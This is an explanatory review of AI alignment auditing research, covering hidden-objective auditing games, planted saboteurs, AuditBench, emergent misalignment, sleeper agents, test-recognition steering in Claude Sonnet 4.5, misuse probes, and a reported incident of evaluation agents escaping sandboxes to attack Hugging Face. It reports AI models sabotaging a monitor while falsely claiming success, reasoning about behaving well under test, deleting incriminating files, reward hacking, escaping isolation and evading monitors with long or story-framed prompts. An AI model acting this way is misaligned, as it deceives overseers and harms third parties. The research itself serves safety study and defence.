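Activation extrapolation does not need an input that produces the output. The main version splits each recorded activation vector into two parts that are uncorrelated across the sample, then combines every first part with every second part. This turns 65,536 real activations into about 4.3 billion artificial ones, some of which may produce the rare token even though no real input in the sample did. The method assumes that the two parts are independent, but uncorrelated parts can still depend on each other.

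Both approaches did better than random sampling, and importance sampling usually did best. Wu and Hilton remain interested in extrapolation because importance sampling, like adversarial training, has to find inputs that cause the behaviour. If developers could estimate the probability of a behaviour without finding its trigger, they could train the model to reduce that estimate. As with training against a probe, though, this might lower the estimate without making the behaviour less likely.

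Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, point out that importance sampling often finds no input that produces the rarest outputs, so it estimates their probability as zero. Wu and Hilton had dealt with zeros by using the true probabilities to adjust every method's estimates. A developer would not have those probabilities, so Wu and Hilton's ranking of the methods may not hold in practice.

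Parulekar and Liu's own method breaks one rare event into a series of more common ones. For example, eight steps that each have a one in ten chance make an event with a one in 100 million chance. The method starts with many activation vectors, keeps those that come closest to producing the target token, makes varied copies of them, and repeats this until the copies produce the token. To keep the copies realistic, it uses a probability distribution fitted to real activations. If that distribution is inaccurate for rare activations, the estimated probability of the token will be wrong too.

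When overestimates and underestimates counted about equally, the new method beat the strongest earlier one on the one-layer and four-layer models and roughly matched it on the two-layer model. When underestimates counted much more heavily, Wu and Hilton's extrapolation method could do better because it tends to overestimate. Parulekar and Liu suggest that overestimating might be preferable in a cautious audit for catastrophic risks.

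An estimate does not guarantee that the true probability is no higher. The experiments also differ greatly from the cases that matter most. They tested whether a model's next token was a particular word, which is easy to check, but an exact test for sabotage would be much harder to write. Even the rarest outputs in these experiments were some 30 trillion times as likely to appear on a random input as a random string is to match the kind of five-token trigger described earlier.

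## Auditing a model for behaviour nobody has named

The methods for estimating rare outputs need an exact description of the bad output. In an alignment audit, the auditor receives a finished model and must find out whether it has an unwanted aim or behaviour, without knowing what that might be.

Researchers measure how well audits work by playing blind auditing games. One team trains a flaw into a model, and auditors who don't know what the flaw is try to identify it.

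### A model with a hidden aim

Samuel Marks, Johannes Treutlein and colleagues published the best-known game of this kind in March 2025, in *Auditing language models for hidden objectives*. They trained a model to pursue a hidden aim, reward-model sycophancy, and not to reveal it. A reward model is a second network that scores answers during reinforcement learning, and a model that is sycophantic towards it gives the answers that should score well, whether or not they serve the user. Three of the four teams of human auditors discovered the aim, according to *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026).

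Goyal and colleagues note that a team with the model's weights and training data uncovered its aim, while the team that could only send it prompts did not. *The Model Organism Lottery* (Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues, 2026) reports that the successful auditors used SAEs among other techniques, and identified the aim by looking at which features were active. Marks's team also prompted the model outside the assistant role, in which it had learned to keep its aim secret. An auditor can have the model write the user's next message instead of its own reply, or continue raw text with no chat format. Both methods require control over the exact text the model receives, which an ordinary chat service does not give.

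Because only one team was restricted to prompts, we can't tell from the game which part of the extra access mattered. An auditor with both the weights and the training data can inspect features, search the data for suspicious documents, or combine the two. Outside auditors rarely have the training data. In simulations with small classifiers, Goyal and colleagues found that the value of access depends on the question. Access to hidden layers was decisive for catching a developer who reported the model's answer to a different input. More queries and a larger probe helped more than hidden-layer access in measuring whether a classifier treated two groups differently.

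### Agents as auditors

Human auditors can play each auditing game only once, because afterwards they know the answer, and there are too few experts for reliable statistics. Anthropic's July 2025 post *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* describes three AI agents that avoid both problems.

The investigator agent played the Marks game using conversation, data analysis and interpretability tools. In a published example, an interpretability tool led it to suspect that the model recommended bottled water too often, which it then confirmed in conversation. A single agent found the hidden aim in only 13 percent of attempts and tended to fixate on an early hypothesis. Anthropic then ran many copies in parallel and had an outer loop combine their findings, which raised the success rate to 42 percent. Ten independent attempts at 13 percent would include at least one success about 75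 percent of the time, so with that many copies the outer loop would often have received the right answer and failed to select it.

Interpretability tools and semantic search of the training data were key to the agent's successes, which fits the human teams' experience. But Anthropic developed the agent using the same game, so its success rate may not carry over to other models.

Another agent ran hundreds of conversations in parallel to look for unspecified problems. It found seven of the 10 planted behaviours, although a person had to read the many suspicious transcripts it produced. The third agent built tests for behaviours that researchers had already named. Its tests distinguished models that had the behaviour from models that didn't in 88 percent of runs. Most failures involved a few subtle or rare behaviours.

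### Three saboteurs and two benign models

Neither the Marks game nor the search for planted behaviours measured false accusations against benign models. *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur* (Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues, 2026) included two benign models in its game, along with three that sabotaged their work for Anthropic. All five came from a version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 with knowledge of the company's internal systems. When asked to repair a crashing program that monitored other models, one saboteur emptied the program's lists of deceptive and self-preserving phrases and reported that it had solved the problem.

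An agent called Petri, which expands short instructions into long test conversations, produced about 2,100 transcripts. Samuel Bowman, who does the same job in Anthropic's pre-release audits, then had two hours to judge the five models, and he identified all of them correctly. He put the chance of sabotage above 97 percent for each saboteur and below 50 percent for each benign model.

In its report, the agent identified only one of the three saboteurs. It had almost always flagged the other two's sabotage when summarising individual transcripts, but it lost this evidence by averaging thousands of scores. The benign models also misbehaved erratically, more than Anthropic's released models do, so their averages looked much like the saboteurs'. Bowman found the sabotage by reading the highest-scoring transcripts.

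The saboteurs had no training in concealment. One transcript contains a model's written reasoning about its hidden goal of sabotage, whether the request was a test, and how good behaviour in a test might win it more freedom later. A model that behaved the same way without writing its reasoning down would have been much harder to catch. Treutlein and colleagues list concealment, subtler sabotage and evaluation awareness as the next things to test.

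### Fifty-six models and thirteen sets of tools

A single flawed model can't show which tools work in general. Sheshadri and colleagues built AuditBench, a collection of 56 models based on Llama 3.3 70B, with 14 hidden behaviours among them. One model favoured Russia's interests in policy discussions. Another gave Anthropic researchers only positive feedback and treated everyone else normally.

They trained each behaviour into four models, using two methods of planting it and two of teaching the model not to admit it. To plant a behaviour, they used either conversations that demonstrated it or 40,000 invented documents that described it. To prevent admissions, they used either supervised fine-tuning on evasive answers or KTO, a method that also trains the model away from examples of admitting the behaviour. (The smaller models from the same project, based on Qwen3-14B, include the seven that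 Kane and colleagues tested with limited-parameter finetuning.)

The auditor was an agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models. It could converse with the suspect model in all 13 set-ups, and in 12 of them it also had another tool. After writing 25,000 tokens, it made ten guesses, and the audit succeeded if any of them described the hidden behaviour. The researchers repeated this 16 times for every combination of model and tools.

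Several tools, including SAEs and steering vectors, worked from the model's internals. The logit lens converts activations from a middle layer directly into scores for the next token. An activation oracle is a language model trained to answer questions about another model's activations. The remaining tools used only text. With prefilling, for instance, the auditor writes the opening words of the model's answer and lets the model continue. In the "scaffolded" versions, an auxiliary model wrote many varied prompts for the auditor and returned all the answers.

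| What the agent had in addition to conversation | Successful audits |
|---|---|
| Scaffolded continuation of raw text | 58.0% |
| Scaffolded writing of user messages | 53.2% |
| Scaffolded prefilling | 51.6% |
| Nothing | 35.5% |
| The same three techniques without scaffolding | 34.5–35.0% |
| Transcripts from Petri | 30.9% |
| A steering vector for honesty | 22.3% |

The three best tools did not use the model's internals. The value of internal tools depended on the audited model's training. On models trained with documents and supervised fine-tuning, the five internal tools raised success from 40.2 to 46.9 percent on average. On the KTO models, they lowered it by 3 to 4 points. The models hardest to audit had learned their behaviour from conversations and then undergone KTO. Average success on these was 22.2 percent, and no tool improved on simply talking to the model by more than 2.1 points.

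AuditBench is easier than a real audit in two ways. The agent knows that every model has a planted behaviour, so the success rates don't measure how often it would wrongly report one in a sound model. The agent also gets ten guesses, which is generous. On the other hand, a more capable agent might have done better with the same tools.

### When a good tool does not help

Sheshadri and colleagues first tested their tools outside the audits, by judging whether the output contained useful information about the hidden behaviour. Some tools that did well on that test did not help the agent. The researchers call this a tool-to-agent gap and give three reasons for it.

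Agents often neglected a tool or used it badly. In two thirds of the runs that offered raw-text continuation, the agent never tried it. When agents used prefilling, they often supplied an opening the model would probably have written anyway.

Noisy tools distracted agents from approaches that would have worked. The honesty vector made models confess to misalignment they did not have, and agents then pursued the false confessions. With Petri's transcripts available, agents questioned the model about a third as often. They recognised the model that deferred to mistaken users more often, in 41 of 64 runs compared with 17 without the transcripts, but recognised the one that withheld information to protect animals less often, in 37 runs compared with 60.

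Agents also failed to turn evidence into the right hypothesis. One model faked solutions to impossible programming problems by hard-coding the answers to the test cases. The agents saw SAE features for the input and output formats of programming competitions but went on asking general questions about puzzles and code.

SAEs did help with a model that opposed AI regulation. The agent identified the behaviour in one of 16 runs with conversation alone and in eight with the SAE, whose features gave it the idea of asking about AI policy. Scaffolded prefilling worked in 15 of 16 runs, so access to the model's internals was not necessary even in this case.

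These results complicate the argument for targeted inspection. A developer can't judge a tool only by whether its output contains the relevant information, because an auditor who doesn't know what to look for has to recognise that information among many false leads.

### Predicting what would change an answer

AuditBench tests whether a tool can reveal a planted flaw. *Would This Change Your Answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) examines whether such tools help to explain behaviour that nobody planted. Its pipeline, CHIVE, gives a model tens of thousands of prompts, mostly from real users, and collects 30 answers to each. Another model flags unexpected behaviour. An agent then edits the prompt in 5 to 15 ways and measures how often the behaviour occurs after each edit, and a judge reviews the experiments.

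In one case, Gemma 3 27B gave the range of the function call randomNum(10, 2) as 2 to 9, when the true range is 2 to 11. After the agent renamed the function's inputs from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b", Gemma made the error in one of 30 answers, down from 26. It had apparently relied on the names instead of doing the arithmetic.

The researchers turned these experiments into a prediction task. A predictor saw the original transcript and one proposed edit, and estimated the probability that the edit would change the behaviour. The correct answer was "yes" if the edit had moved the behaviour's frequency by at least 50 percentage points, and "no" if it had moved it by at most 15. Some predictors could also make five calls to a tool that read the model's activations. The tool was an activation oracle, an SAE or a natural language autoencoder (Anthropic's tool for translating activations into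 text).

None of the tools improved the predictions. This held for two suspect models and for predictors from three companies. In the main tests the predictor was Claude Opus 4.8, a much stronger model than AuditBench's auditor. The tools changed some predictions, but they misled the predictor about as much as they helped. Their output usually mentioned both the part of the prompt in question and the behaviour, but almost never included a claim that one caused the other. For edits that changed the behaviour, the natural language autoencoder's output included such a claim in 0.6 percent of cases.

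Karvonen and colleagues offer a plausible explanation for why similar tools succeed in auditing games. A planted quirk often appears in the activations as a concept unrelated to the prompt. In a model trained to keep a word secret, for example, an auditor can look for concepts that are active but appear nowhere in the conversation. Something in the prompt usually causes a natural behaviour, so no active concept looks out of place.

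The test excluded steering and ablation, the methods best suited to showing causes, because intervening in the model would come close to running the experiment that the predictor had to predict. The result therefore covers only tools that read activations. Anyone who can edit the prompt can also run the experiment and answer these questions directly. Internal tools might still be more useful where no such experiment exists, as when a developer wants to know whether unspoken evaluation awareness changed a model's behaviour, but in those cases nobody can check the tool's answer.

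People often defend these tools as a source of hypotheses for other methods to check. Karvonen and colleagues examined four published cases in which Anthropic's autoencoder had suggested the cause of a strange behaviour. In each case, Claude Opus could guess the same cause from a description of the behaviour alone. Four cases are very few, but it is useful to compare any internal tool's suggestions with what a capable model would have guessed without the tool.

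### Traces left by narrow training

If planted flaws are unusually visible, success in auditing games says less about natural ones. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, measured how visible they are. Narrow finetuning means further training on data about one subject, which is how researchers make most model organisms. The team compared 33 organisms, with between 1 and 32 billion parameters, with the models they came from. On 10,000 samples of unrelated web text, they calculated

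δⱼ = average over x of [ h_after(x, j) − h_before(x, j) ]

where h(x, j) is the middle-layer activation at token j of text x, before or after the finetuning, and j covers the first five tokens. If the training had affected the model only in relevant situations, δ should contain little information about it on random text.

The researchers converted δ into words and also used it as a steering vector, and both methods gave clues to what a model had been trained on. For a model trained on false facts about baking cakes, the likely words included "culinary", and steering made the model answer a request for a joke with something like a baking manual. For a model trained to give risky financial advice, the words included "stocks" and "investments". An agent with this information did more than twice as well at identifying the general purpose of the training as agents that could only chat with the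 models, and more than 30 times as well at identifying specific details.

Minder and colleagues suspect that the traces come from a form of overfitting. All the training examples concern one subject, so the model can lower its error slightly by representing that subject all the time. Removing this bias made the model do worse on the single-subject training data and better on unrelated text. Mixing ordinary text into the training data mostly removed the traces, although it sometimes also weakened the planted behaviour.

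### The lottery of training methods

Mixing in ordinary data is not a reliable solution. Szablewski and colleagues trained 61 small model organisms with three harmless quirks, such as mentioning submarines whenever military matters came up. They used seven training methods for each quirk and adjusted the training so that, within each family, the models showed the quirk about equally often. An auditing tool should then do about equally well on all of them, unless it is responding to how the researchers planted the quirk.

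Some tools did better than others. The gap between the easiest and hardest versions of a quirk was often large, and their ranking by difficulty changed with the quirk, tool or base model. In eight comparisons with activation oracles, mixing in unrelated data made the quirk harder to read in two, easier in two and left it about the same in four. Retraining one family with its data in a different order barely changed the results, so the differences between methods were not just random variation.

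The most realistic method put the quirk into the preference data that the developer had used in the model's original training. It usually produced some of the models that were hardest to interpret. Szablewski and colleagues also trained 96 "student" models on ordinary-looking answers from models that already had a quirk. Activation oracles identified the quirk 16.3 percent of the time in students of trained organisms and 41.1 percent of the time in organisms trained directly. These models have only about a billion parameters, and a quirk about submarines is very different from deception. The best results also required the original model for comparison, which an auditor of a new frontier system may not have.

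These findings suggest that auditing games make internal tools look better than they are, but the games can also make them look worse. *How to train your model organism* (Wang, Bau and Wallace, 2026) found that narrow training can damage a model so badly that tools stop working on it. The study examined 80 organisms that applied a hidden rule to decisions such as whether to buy a car. They had learned to answer only "yes" or "no", and some gave no explanation even when asked. The researchers retrained them with a gentler method that learns from pairs of better and worse answers. The logit lens improved most at recovering the rule in the models whose general abilities had recovered most. Across 19 of the organisms with harmless quirks, general knowledge and success with the logit lens correlated at 0.76.

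Researchers usually don't report the damage. All 11 earlier works that Wang, Bau and Wallace reviewed measured how often the planted behaviour appeared, but none fully measured whether the model could still hold an ordinary conversation. Wang, Bau and Wallace's own remedy resembles Lethe's repair. They average the organism's weights with those of the original model, but stop while the planted behaviour is still strong.

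Training artefacts can make a flaw easier or harder to find, so developers can't correct a benchmark's optimistic scores by subtracting a fixed amount. They can instead test each tool on model organisms made in many ways and see whether its advantage holds up. AuditBench's internal tools do poorly by that standard, because their advantage disappeared on the harder models.

### Misalignment that nobody trained for directly

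Emergent misalignment gives a better reason to trust model organisms. Earlier researchers had fine-tuned GPT-4o on insecure code and found that it also gave malicious answers to unrelated questions, a side effect they had not planted. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) produced the same effect at OpenAI by training models on bad advice about health, law, car maintenance and other subjects. When asked for quick ways to make money, one model trained on incorrect car advice suggested robbing a bank and starting a Ponzi scheme.

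To find the cause, they trained an SAE with 2.1 million features on GPT-4o's activations and followed three steps.

1. They gave the original and misaligned models the same 44 questions and selected the 1,000 features whose average activation had risen most.
2. They strengthened each of these features in the original model and kept the 10 that caused the most misaligned answers without making the model incoherent.
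3. They weakened those 10 in the misaligned models and checked whether the bad behaviour decreased.

The feature with the strongest control over misalignment responded to text about a "toxic persona". Strengthening it made the original model malicious, and weakening it suppressed the malice in the misaligned models. The feature was active in every misaligned model examined, and it sometimes revealed that a training procedure was producing misalignment before the model's sampled answers did. Fine-tuning a model on 200 harmless examples was enough to suppress the misalignment caused by the insecure code.

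*Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues, 2026) reports similar results with four open-weight models. Steering a single feature made aligned models give misaligned answers up to 62 percent of the time, and returned misaligned models almost to normal. Web documents that activated these features contained stories of villains and domination, which supports the idea that the models learned the personas in pretraining and later training only strengthened them. If natural misalignment also draws on concepts a model already has, an SAE trained on ordinary text could have features for it.

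This is the best case for targeted inspection in an audit, but OpenAI's team already had questions that brought out the misbehaviour. An auditor looking for something that appears only under unknown conditions could not follow the same steps. The training data was also mostly artificial. With natural human-written data, broad misalignment appeared only when the fine-tuned model had become somewhat incoherent or the original was already slightly misaligned. When the researchers trained models that cheated on real coding tasks, the models did not become broadly malicious, but became more deceptive and more likely to undermine oversight. The toxic persona might be a poor indicator of that kind of problem. Suppressing the misalignment with 200 examples also does not show that the mechanism is gone, for the same reasons as with repaired backdoors.

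### Whether sleeper agents represent natural deception

The same doubts apply to the sleeper agents. Critics argue that studying them reveals little about a model that becomes deceptive on its own, since the researchers planted both the trigger and the deceptive reasoning. Wang, Bau and Wallace add in their review that the original study measured the models' general knowledge but not whether their activations looked natural. Hubinger and his colleagues reply that they asked only how safety training would affect a deceptive model if one existed.

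The two main results from these models depend on realism to different degrees. One is that safety training left the backdoor in place. This is a counterexample to the claim that training a model to behave well would remove any hidden bad behaviour, and a counterexample does not have to be typical.

The success of Anthropic's probe depends much more on how closely the sleeper agents resemble naturally deceptive models, because natural deception might not leave as strong a signal. Minder and colleagues did not test the sleeper agents, but they found that narrow training can produce strong signals that broader training may not produce. The sleeper agents are therefore better evidence that ordinary safety training can fail than they are evidence that inspecting activations will succeed.

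### What a clean audit is worth

Suppose an auditor thinks there is a 10 percent chance that a model has a serious hidden flaw, and the audit would find such a flaw 60 percent of the time. The audit finds nothing. Let π be the initial probability and d the detection rate. If the audit never accuses a sound model, the remaining probability is

π(1 − d) / (π(1 − d) + 1 − π) = 0.04 / 0.94 ≈ 4.3 percent

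Of 1,000 such models, 100 have a flaw and 900 don't. The audit catches 60 of the flawed models, so 940 models pass, and 40 of those, or about 4 percent, are flawed. A pass should make the auditor more confident, but a 4 percent chance of a serious flaw is still far too high for a system that could cause a catastrophe. To bring it down to one in 1,000, the audit would have to catch about 99.1 percent of flawed models.

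The detection rate is hard to know, and the estimates here all come from planted flaws. If the rate matched the average on AuditBench's hardest models, a clean audit would lower the probability of a flaw only from 10 percent to about 8 percent. If it matched the best tool's 86.6 percent on the easiest models, the probability would fall to about 1.5 percent. Treutlein and colleagues' auditor caught all three saboteurs, but an auditor that detects only 37 percent of saboteurs would have about a 5 percent chance of doing the same.

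A second audit helps if it catches flaws that the first one missed. If two independent audits each detect 60 percent of flaws, the remaining probability of a flaw is about 1.7 percent. Audits that combine internal tools with conversation may therefore be worth more than the separate success rates suggest, provided that the tools catch flaws that conversation misses.

An average detection rate also hides differences between flaws. Suppose the original 10 percent chance of a flaw is split evenly between obvious flaws, which the audit finds 95 percent of the time, and concealed aims, which it finds 25 percent of the time. The average detection rate is still 60 percent and the chance of a flaw after a clean audit is still about 4.3 percent, but concealed aims now account for nearly 94 percent of that remaining risk.

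## Targeted inspection of frontier models

When developers inspect their own largest models, nobody has planted the behaviour or knows the right answer. They publish some of their findings in system cards, the reports on abilities and safety tests that accompany a model's release. The DeepMind team's main example of useful partial understanding comes from the card for Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic released in September 2025.

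### A test that Claude Sonnet 4.5 recognised

Anthropic tested Claude Sonnet 4.5 on 100 invented scenarios that gave it a chance to misbehave. In one, a company's AI assistant has been sharing proprietary techniques with students. A compliance scan is about to expose this, but the assistant could use a maintenance window to delete the files without leaving a record. The previous model, Claude Sonnet 4, took a misaligned action in about 11 percent of the scenarios. Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 System Card* reports that Sonnet 4.5 took none, but that in more than 80 percent of the scenarios it remarked that the situation looked like a test.

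Its good behaviour might therefore have depended on recognising the test. To find out, the researchers ran the scenarios again and suppressed this recognition by subtracting a multiple of a vector from the model's activations at every token. They tried 14 vectors, four of which came from pairs of short prompts. In one pair, the first prompt stated that the assistant was undergoing testing in a simulated conversation with a user, and the second stated that the assistant was having a conversation with a user. That pair's vector was the difference between the model's activations at the last token of each prompt.

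The other ten vectors were SAE features. Four had become more active on misalignment tests during training, including one that people had labelled "fake or suspicious content". The researchers found the other six less systematically, for example by looking for features that were active when the model wrote about being tested.

Suppressing any of the 14 vectors made the model mention tests less often, and suppressing some of them also made it start misbehaving. The highest rate of misaligned actions was 8 to 9 percent, and for most of the vectors the rate was between 1 and 5 percent or zero. *Balancing Rigor and Utility*, a review of the DeepMind post on the forum LessWrong, describes 8 percent as a more believable score than zero. But that figure is the highest of 14 results on one set of 100 prompts, so chance probably raised it somewhat. It also comes from a model whose activations researchers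 had altered, so the experiment doesn't show how often the unaltered model would misbehave in a real situation of the same kind.

### Controls for the steering experiment

Any strong disturbance might make a model behave badly, so Anthropic repeated the experiment with ten randomly chosen SAE features, scaled to the same length as the other features. The random features reduced talk of testing by less and caused no misaligned actions. This is good evidence that the content of the vectors mattered. The control is less exact for the four vectors from prompt pairs, because the researchers did not scale those to the same length. They also chose the steering strengths by hand, aiming for the largest effect that left the model coherent, and excluded garbled answers.

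Anthropic itself raises a second possibility, that a vector combines recognition of a test with something else, such as a disposition to behave ethically, so that subtracting it creates misbehaviour. The company can't rule this out, but considers it less likely because neither the prompts nor the feature labels refer to good or bad conduct. Researchers could check by subtracting the same vectors in situations that the model has no reason to think are tests. Removing the recognition should make little difference there, so a rise in misbehaviour would mean that the vector also contained something else.

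One of Anthropic's other evaluations is close to this check. In scenarios about financial crime, Sonnet 4.5 mentioned being tested only 10 percent of the time, though it may have recognised more of the tests without saying so, and steering never made it misbehave. In 50 scenarios about sabotaging research, it mentioned being tested every time, and steering raised its rate of misaligned actions from zero to a few percent. Claude Sonnet 4 had misbehaved in more than 40 percent of the sabotage scenarios.

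The researchers also examined whether the features mattered without steering, using 1,000 answers from an earlier snapshot of the model, which misbehaved more often than the final one. Among the answers that did not mention a test, the features' activity predicted misbehaviour slightly better than chance. The features therefore explain only a small part of the variation in the model's behaviour.

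In the scenario with the incriminating files, the model without steering refused to delete them and did not mention a test. With the testing vector suppressed, it did its routine tasks and then deleted the files. This suggests that an unstated awareness of being tested had influenced its refusal. But the steered model deleted the files without reasoning about whether it should, which is unusual when the model misbehaves without steering. Anthropic says the intervention may simply have damaged the model's reasoning.

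### What the case implies for partial understanding

Anthropic steered the model along a few directions in its activations and showed that part of its good score depended on recognising the test. It says it does not understand how the model recognises a test or why doing so changes its behaviour, but this finding did not require that knowledge. Another part of the score was probably genuine, because Sonnet 4.5 misbehaved less than Sonnet 4 even under the most effective steering. The earlier snapshot was more sensitive to steering, which sometimes made it misbehave more than Sonnet 4 had.

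The case also shows that a safety test can stop working without any sign in its results. A fall from 11 percent to zero looks the same whether the model has improved or has learned to recognise the scenarios. Researchers had a reason to look for the corresponding vectors only because the model's written answers kept mentioning tests. If the model had recognised the tests without mentioning them, it would have scored the same zero and researchers would have had no such warning. *Balancing Rigor and Utility* makes this problem its main criticism of the DeepMind strategy, which offers no method for noticing that a proxy task has stopped tracking the real goal.

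Anthropic also had a simpler method that used only the scores each model gives to possible next tokens. Logit diff amplification exaggerates the difference between a new model and an older one:

z = z_new + α(z_new − z_old)

Setting α to zero gives the new model, and setting it to −1 gives the old one. At α = 1, Sonnet 4.5 said that a scenario seemed designed to pressure it, although the excerpt of its ordinary answer in the card contained no such suspicion. A developer can therefore bring out some unspoken awareness of testing without looking at activations. Steering adds evidence about whether that awareness affects the model's behaviour.

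### Reading what a model could say

Anthropic recommended in the Sonnet 4.5 card that developers make internal inspection a standard part of pre-release evaluations. *Section 4b*, an outside summary, reports that Anthropic's card for Claude Mythos Preview, a 2026 model, also includes analyses of the model's internals.

Its interpretability researchers have since proposed that some of a model's activations have a special role. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, from July 2026, borrows an idea from neuroscience. Most of the brain's activity, such as adjusting posture, goes on without a person's awareness. A small part is available for the person to describe, hold in mind and use in deliberate reasoning, and some neuroscientists call the system that makes it available a global workspace. The title states the researchers' claim that language models have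 something similar, made up of representations they can put into words. To find these representations, the researchers introduce a tool called the Jacobian lens. (A Jacobian is a table of derivatives, which gives the effect of a small change in each input on each output of a computation.)

If the claim is right, it would help targeted inspection considerably, because a developer worried about deliberate deception could concentrate on a small, readable part of the network and leave the rest unexplained. But the same analogy implies that most processing would take place outside the workspace, so a behaviour that had become automatic, as a heavily trained backdoor might, could occur without entering it. A readable representation also may not cause the behaviour that follows. The earlier tools that Karvonen and colleagues tested almost never produced output that connected a cause to its effect.

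Outsiders have so far been able to check only part of this work. Anthropic's *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* includes comments from Stanislas Dehaene and Lionel Naccache, two of the neuroscientists who developed the workspace theory of the brain. *J-Space*, published on Hugging Face, explains the Jacobian lens and reproduces a small example on an open model. Repeating the experiments on Claude would require access to its activations, which Anthropic does not give the public.

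### Probes in commercial products

Monitoring for a specific behaviour is the kind of targeted inspection closest to routine use. Google DeepMind and Anthropic have both built probes to detect dangerous requests from users. Because these probes target misuse, they don't show whether probes can detect a model's own hidden aims, but they have been run on a greater volume and variety of traffic than laboratory tests provide.

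Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026), in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, tried to detect requests for help with cyberattacks in prompts to Gemini 2.5 Flash. A separate language model can do this, but it has to process every prompt again, which could double the cost of the service if the monitoring model is as capable as the one it monitors. A probe costs less than a ten-thousandth as much.

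The difficulty was length. A simple linear probe scores each of a prompt's n tokens and takes the average:

s = (1/n) Σ w · hⱼ

When a probe averages its scores over every token, a harmful request that takes up 100 tokens of a 900,000-token prompt gets one nine-thousandth of the weight. When the researchers hid attacks among large amounts of computer code, the averaging probe missed 99 percent of them. Using the highest score in the prompt avoids this dilution, but a long harmless prompt is then more likely to trigger a false alarm, because it has more tokens that could look suspicious. One probe of this kind flagged 82 percent of long harmless prompts.

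As a compromise, the researchers took a weighted average over every run of ten tokens and used the highest. A brief request then stands out, while a single odd token has less effect. The table compares this probe with some alternatives. The weighted error in the last column combines these figures with results on other kinds of prompt.

| Monitor | Long attacks missed | False alarms on long harmless prompts | Attacks missed when rewritten as a narrative | Weighted error |
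|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe, average of all tokens | 99.1% | 0.5% | 47.6% | 6.18% |
| Probe using the highest token scores | 0% | 82.1% | 38.5% | 38.14% |
| Probe using the highest ten-token average | 3.0% | 1.2% | 42.5% | 2.64% |
| Attention probe trained on long prompts | 1.3% | 1.2% | 35.5% | 2.38% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash as a separate monitor | 6.1% | 0.7% | 20.7% | 2.04% |

The ten-token probe was trained only on short prompts. Training on long prompts also worked, but cost 22 times as much because the activations for prompts of up to a million tokens did not fit in the training hardware's memory.

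The weighted error of 2.64 percent counts a false alarm on ordinary traffic ten times as heavily as a missed attack, since attacks are very rare, so it is not the share of attacks that the probe misses. The same probe missed 26 percent of attacks that developed over several turns of conversation and 42 percent of those that another model had rewritten as part of a story. Flash did better on both, but it raised about twice as many false alarms on legitimate security questions, such as how a well-known data breach happened.

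The probe and Flash can be combined, with the probe deciding the clear cases and passing the uncertain ones to Flash. When about 8 percent of prompts were passed on, the combination had a lower error than either had alone, though the margins of uncertainty were wide. Kramár and colleagues say that their findings informed the probes Google now uses to protect Gemini, but also that their techniques do not significantly reduce the success of attackers who adapt to the defence.

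Anthropic's system looks for help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, describe how a linear probe reads activations from all the layers of Claude as it answers. When the score passes a threshold, a second classifier, built from the smaller model Claude Haiku 4.5, examines the exchange. The final score is

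z = 0.55 · z_probe + 0.45 · z_classifier

In a month-long trial on real traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5, the probe passed about 5.5 percent of exchanges to the second stage, and the whole system flagged 0.05 percent of queries for refusal. The system needed about a fortieth as much computation as a version in which a language model read everything. A probe on all the layers of a 27-billion-parameter model takes an estimated 377,000 arithmetic operations per token, compared with 8 billion for a separate 4-billion-parameter model.

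The probe also added information that the classifiers did not provide. Its scores matched a separate classifier's less closely than two separate classifiers' scores matched each other. Averaging the probe's scores with one classifier's stopped more attacks than averaging the two classifiers' scores. This directly supports Nanda's case for using internal methods as an extra layer of defence.

Testers spent about 1,700 hours trying to defeat the whole system. In roughly 198,000 attempts, they found one serious weakness, an attack that obtained detailed answers to more than five of eight forbidden questions. The previous generation of the system had 13 such weaknesses in 695,000 attempts. At that rate, 198,000 attempts would be expected to reveal between three and four. If the attempts are treated as independent, the chance of finding one or none would still be about 12 percent. The new system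 clearly needs much less computation to run. The evidence that it is also harder to defeat is encouraging but rests on very few discovered weaknesses.

Testing on long conversations is also limited. Cunningham and colleagues cut conversations to 20,000 tokens when they compared Anthropic's probe with other classifiers, while the long prompts that defeated Google's simple probe averaged more than 900,000. Anthropic's probe uses a moving average of recent tokens, which should prevent long prompts from diluting the signal. When Google's team tried a moving average with its own simple linear probe, the probe caught nearly all the long attacks but also flagged 14 percent of the long harmless prompts. Anthropic trains its probe differently, partly to prevent this kind of false alarm, so the figure may not apply to it.

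### The intrusion into Hugging Face

In both of these products, the developer knew what to look for and had thousands of examples. An incident in July 2026 is a harder test of the premise that developers can name dangerous behaviours in advance or discover them in time. OpenAI was measuring its models' hacking ability with ExploitGym, a set of tasks in which an agent must exploit a given weakness in a program and retrieve a hidden string, or flag, as proof. The agents worked in isolated environments, but some broke out, reached the internet and compromised parts of the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

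OpenAI invited two staff members of METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, and one from Redwood Research to examine the agents' behaviour. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on a message board they had improvised inside Artifactory, the service that supplied them with software packages. About 700 of the agents joined the attack.

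Many of the agents had tasks that could not be solved as intended. They had worked out how to generate the flags, but believed that the scoring system would read their transcripts and reject a flag they had not earned. OpenAI had not set up any such check. According to Wijk and colleagues, the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scoring worked, while OpenAI describes them as looking for the solutions, but this was reward hacking on either account.

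OpenAI had published research on that behaviour, which it calls reward hacking, a decade earlier, and it describes the problem as common to all current frontier models. The term covers everything from looking up an answer in a program's version history to a coordinated attack on another company. OpenAI describes the incident as the first known case of a group of AI agents attacking without authorisation. A detector trained on familiar kinds of cheating might or might not have recognised it, and neither investigation reports testing this. OpenAI also notes that developers sometimes want a model to find a shortcut, which makes examples hard to label.

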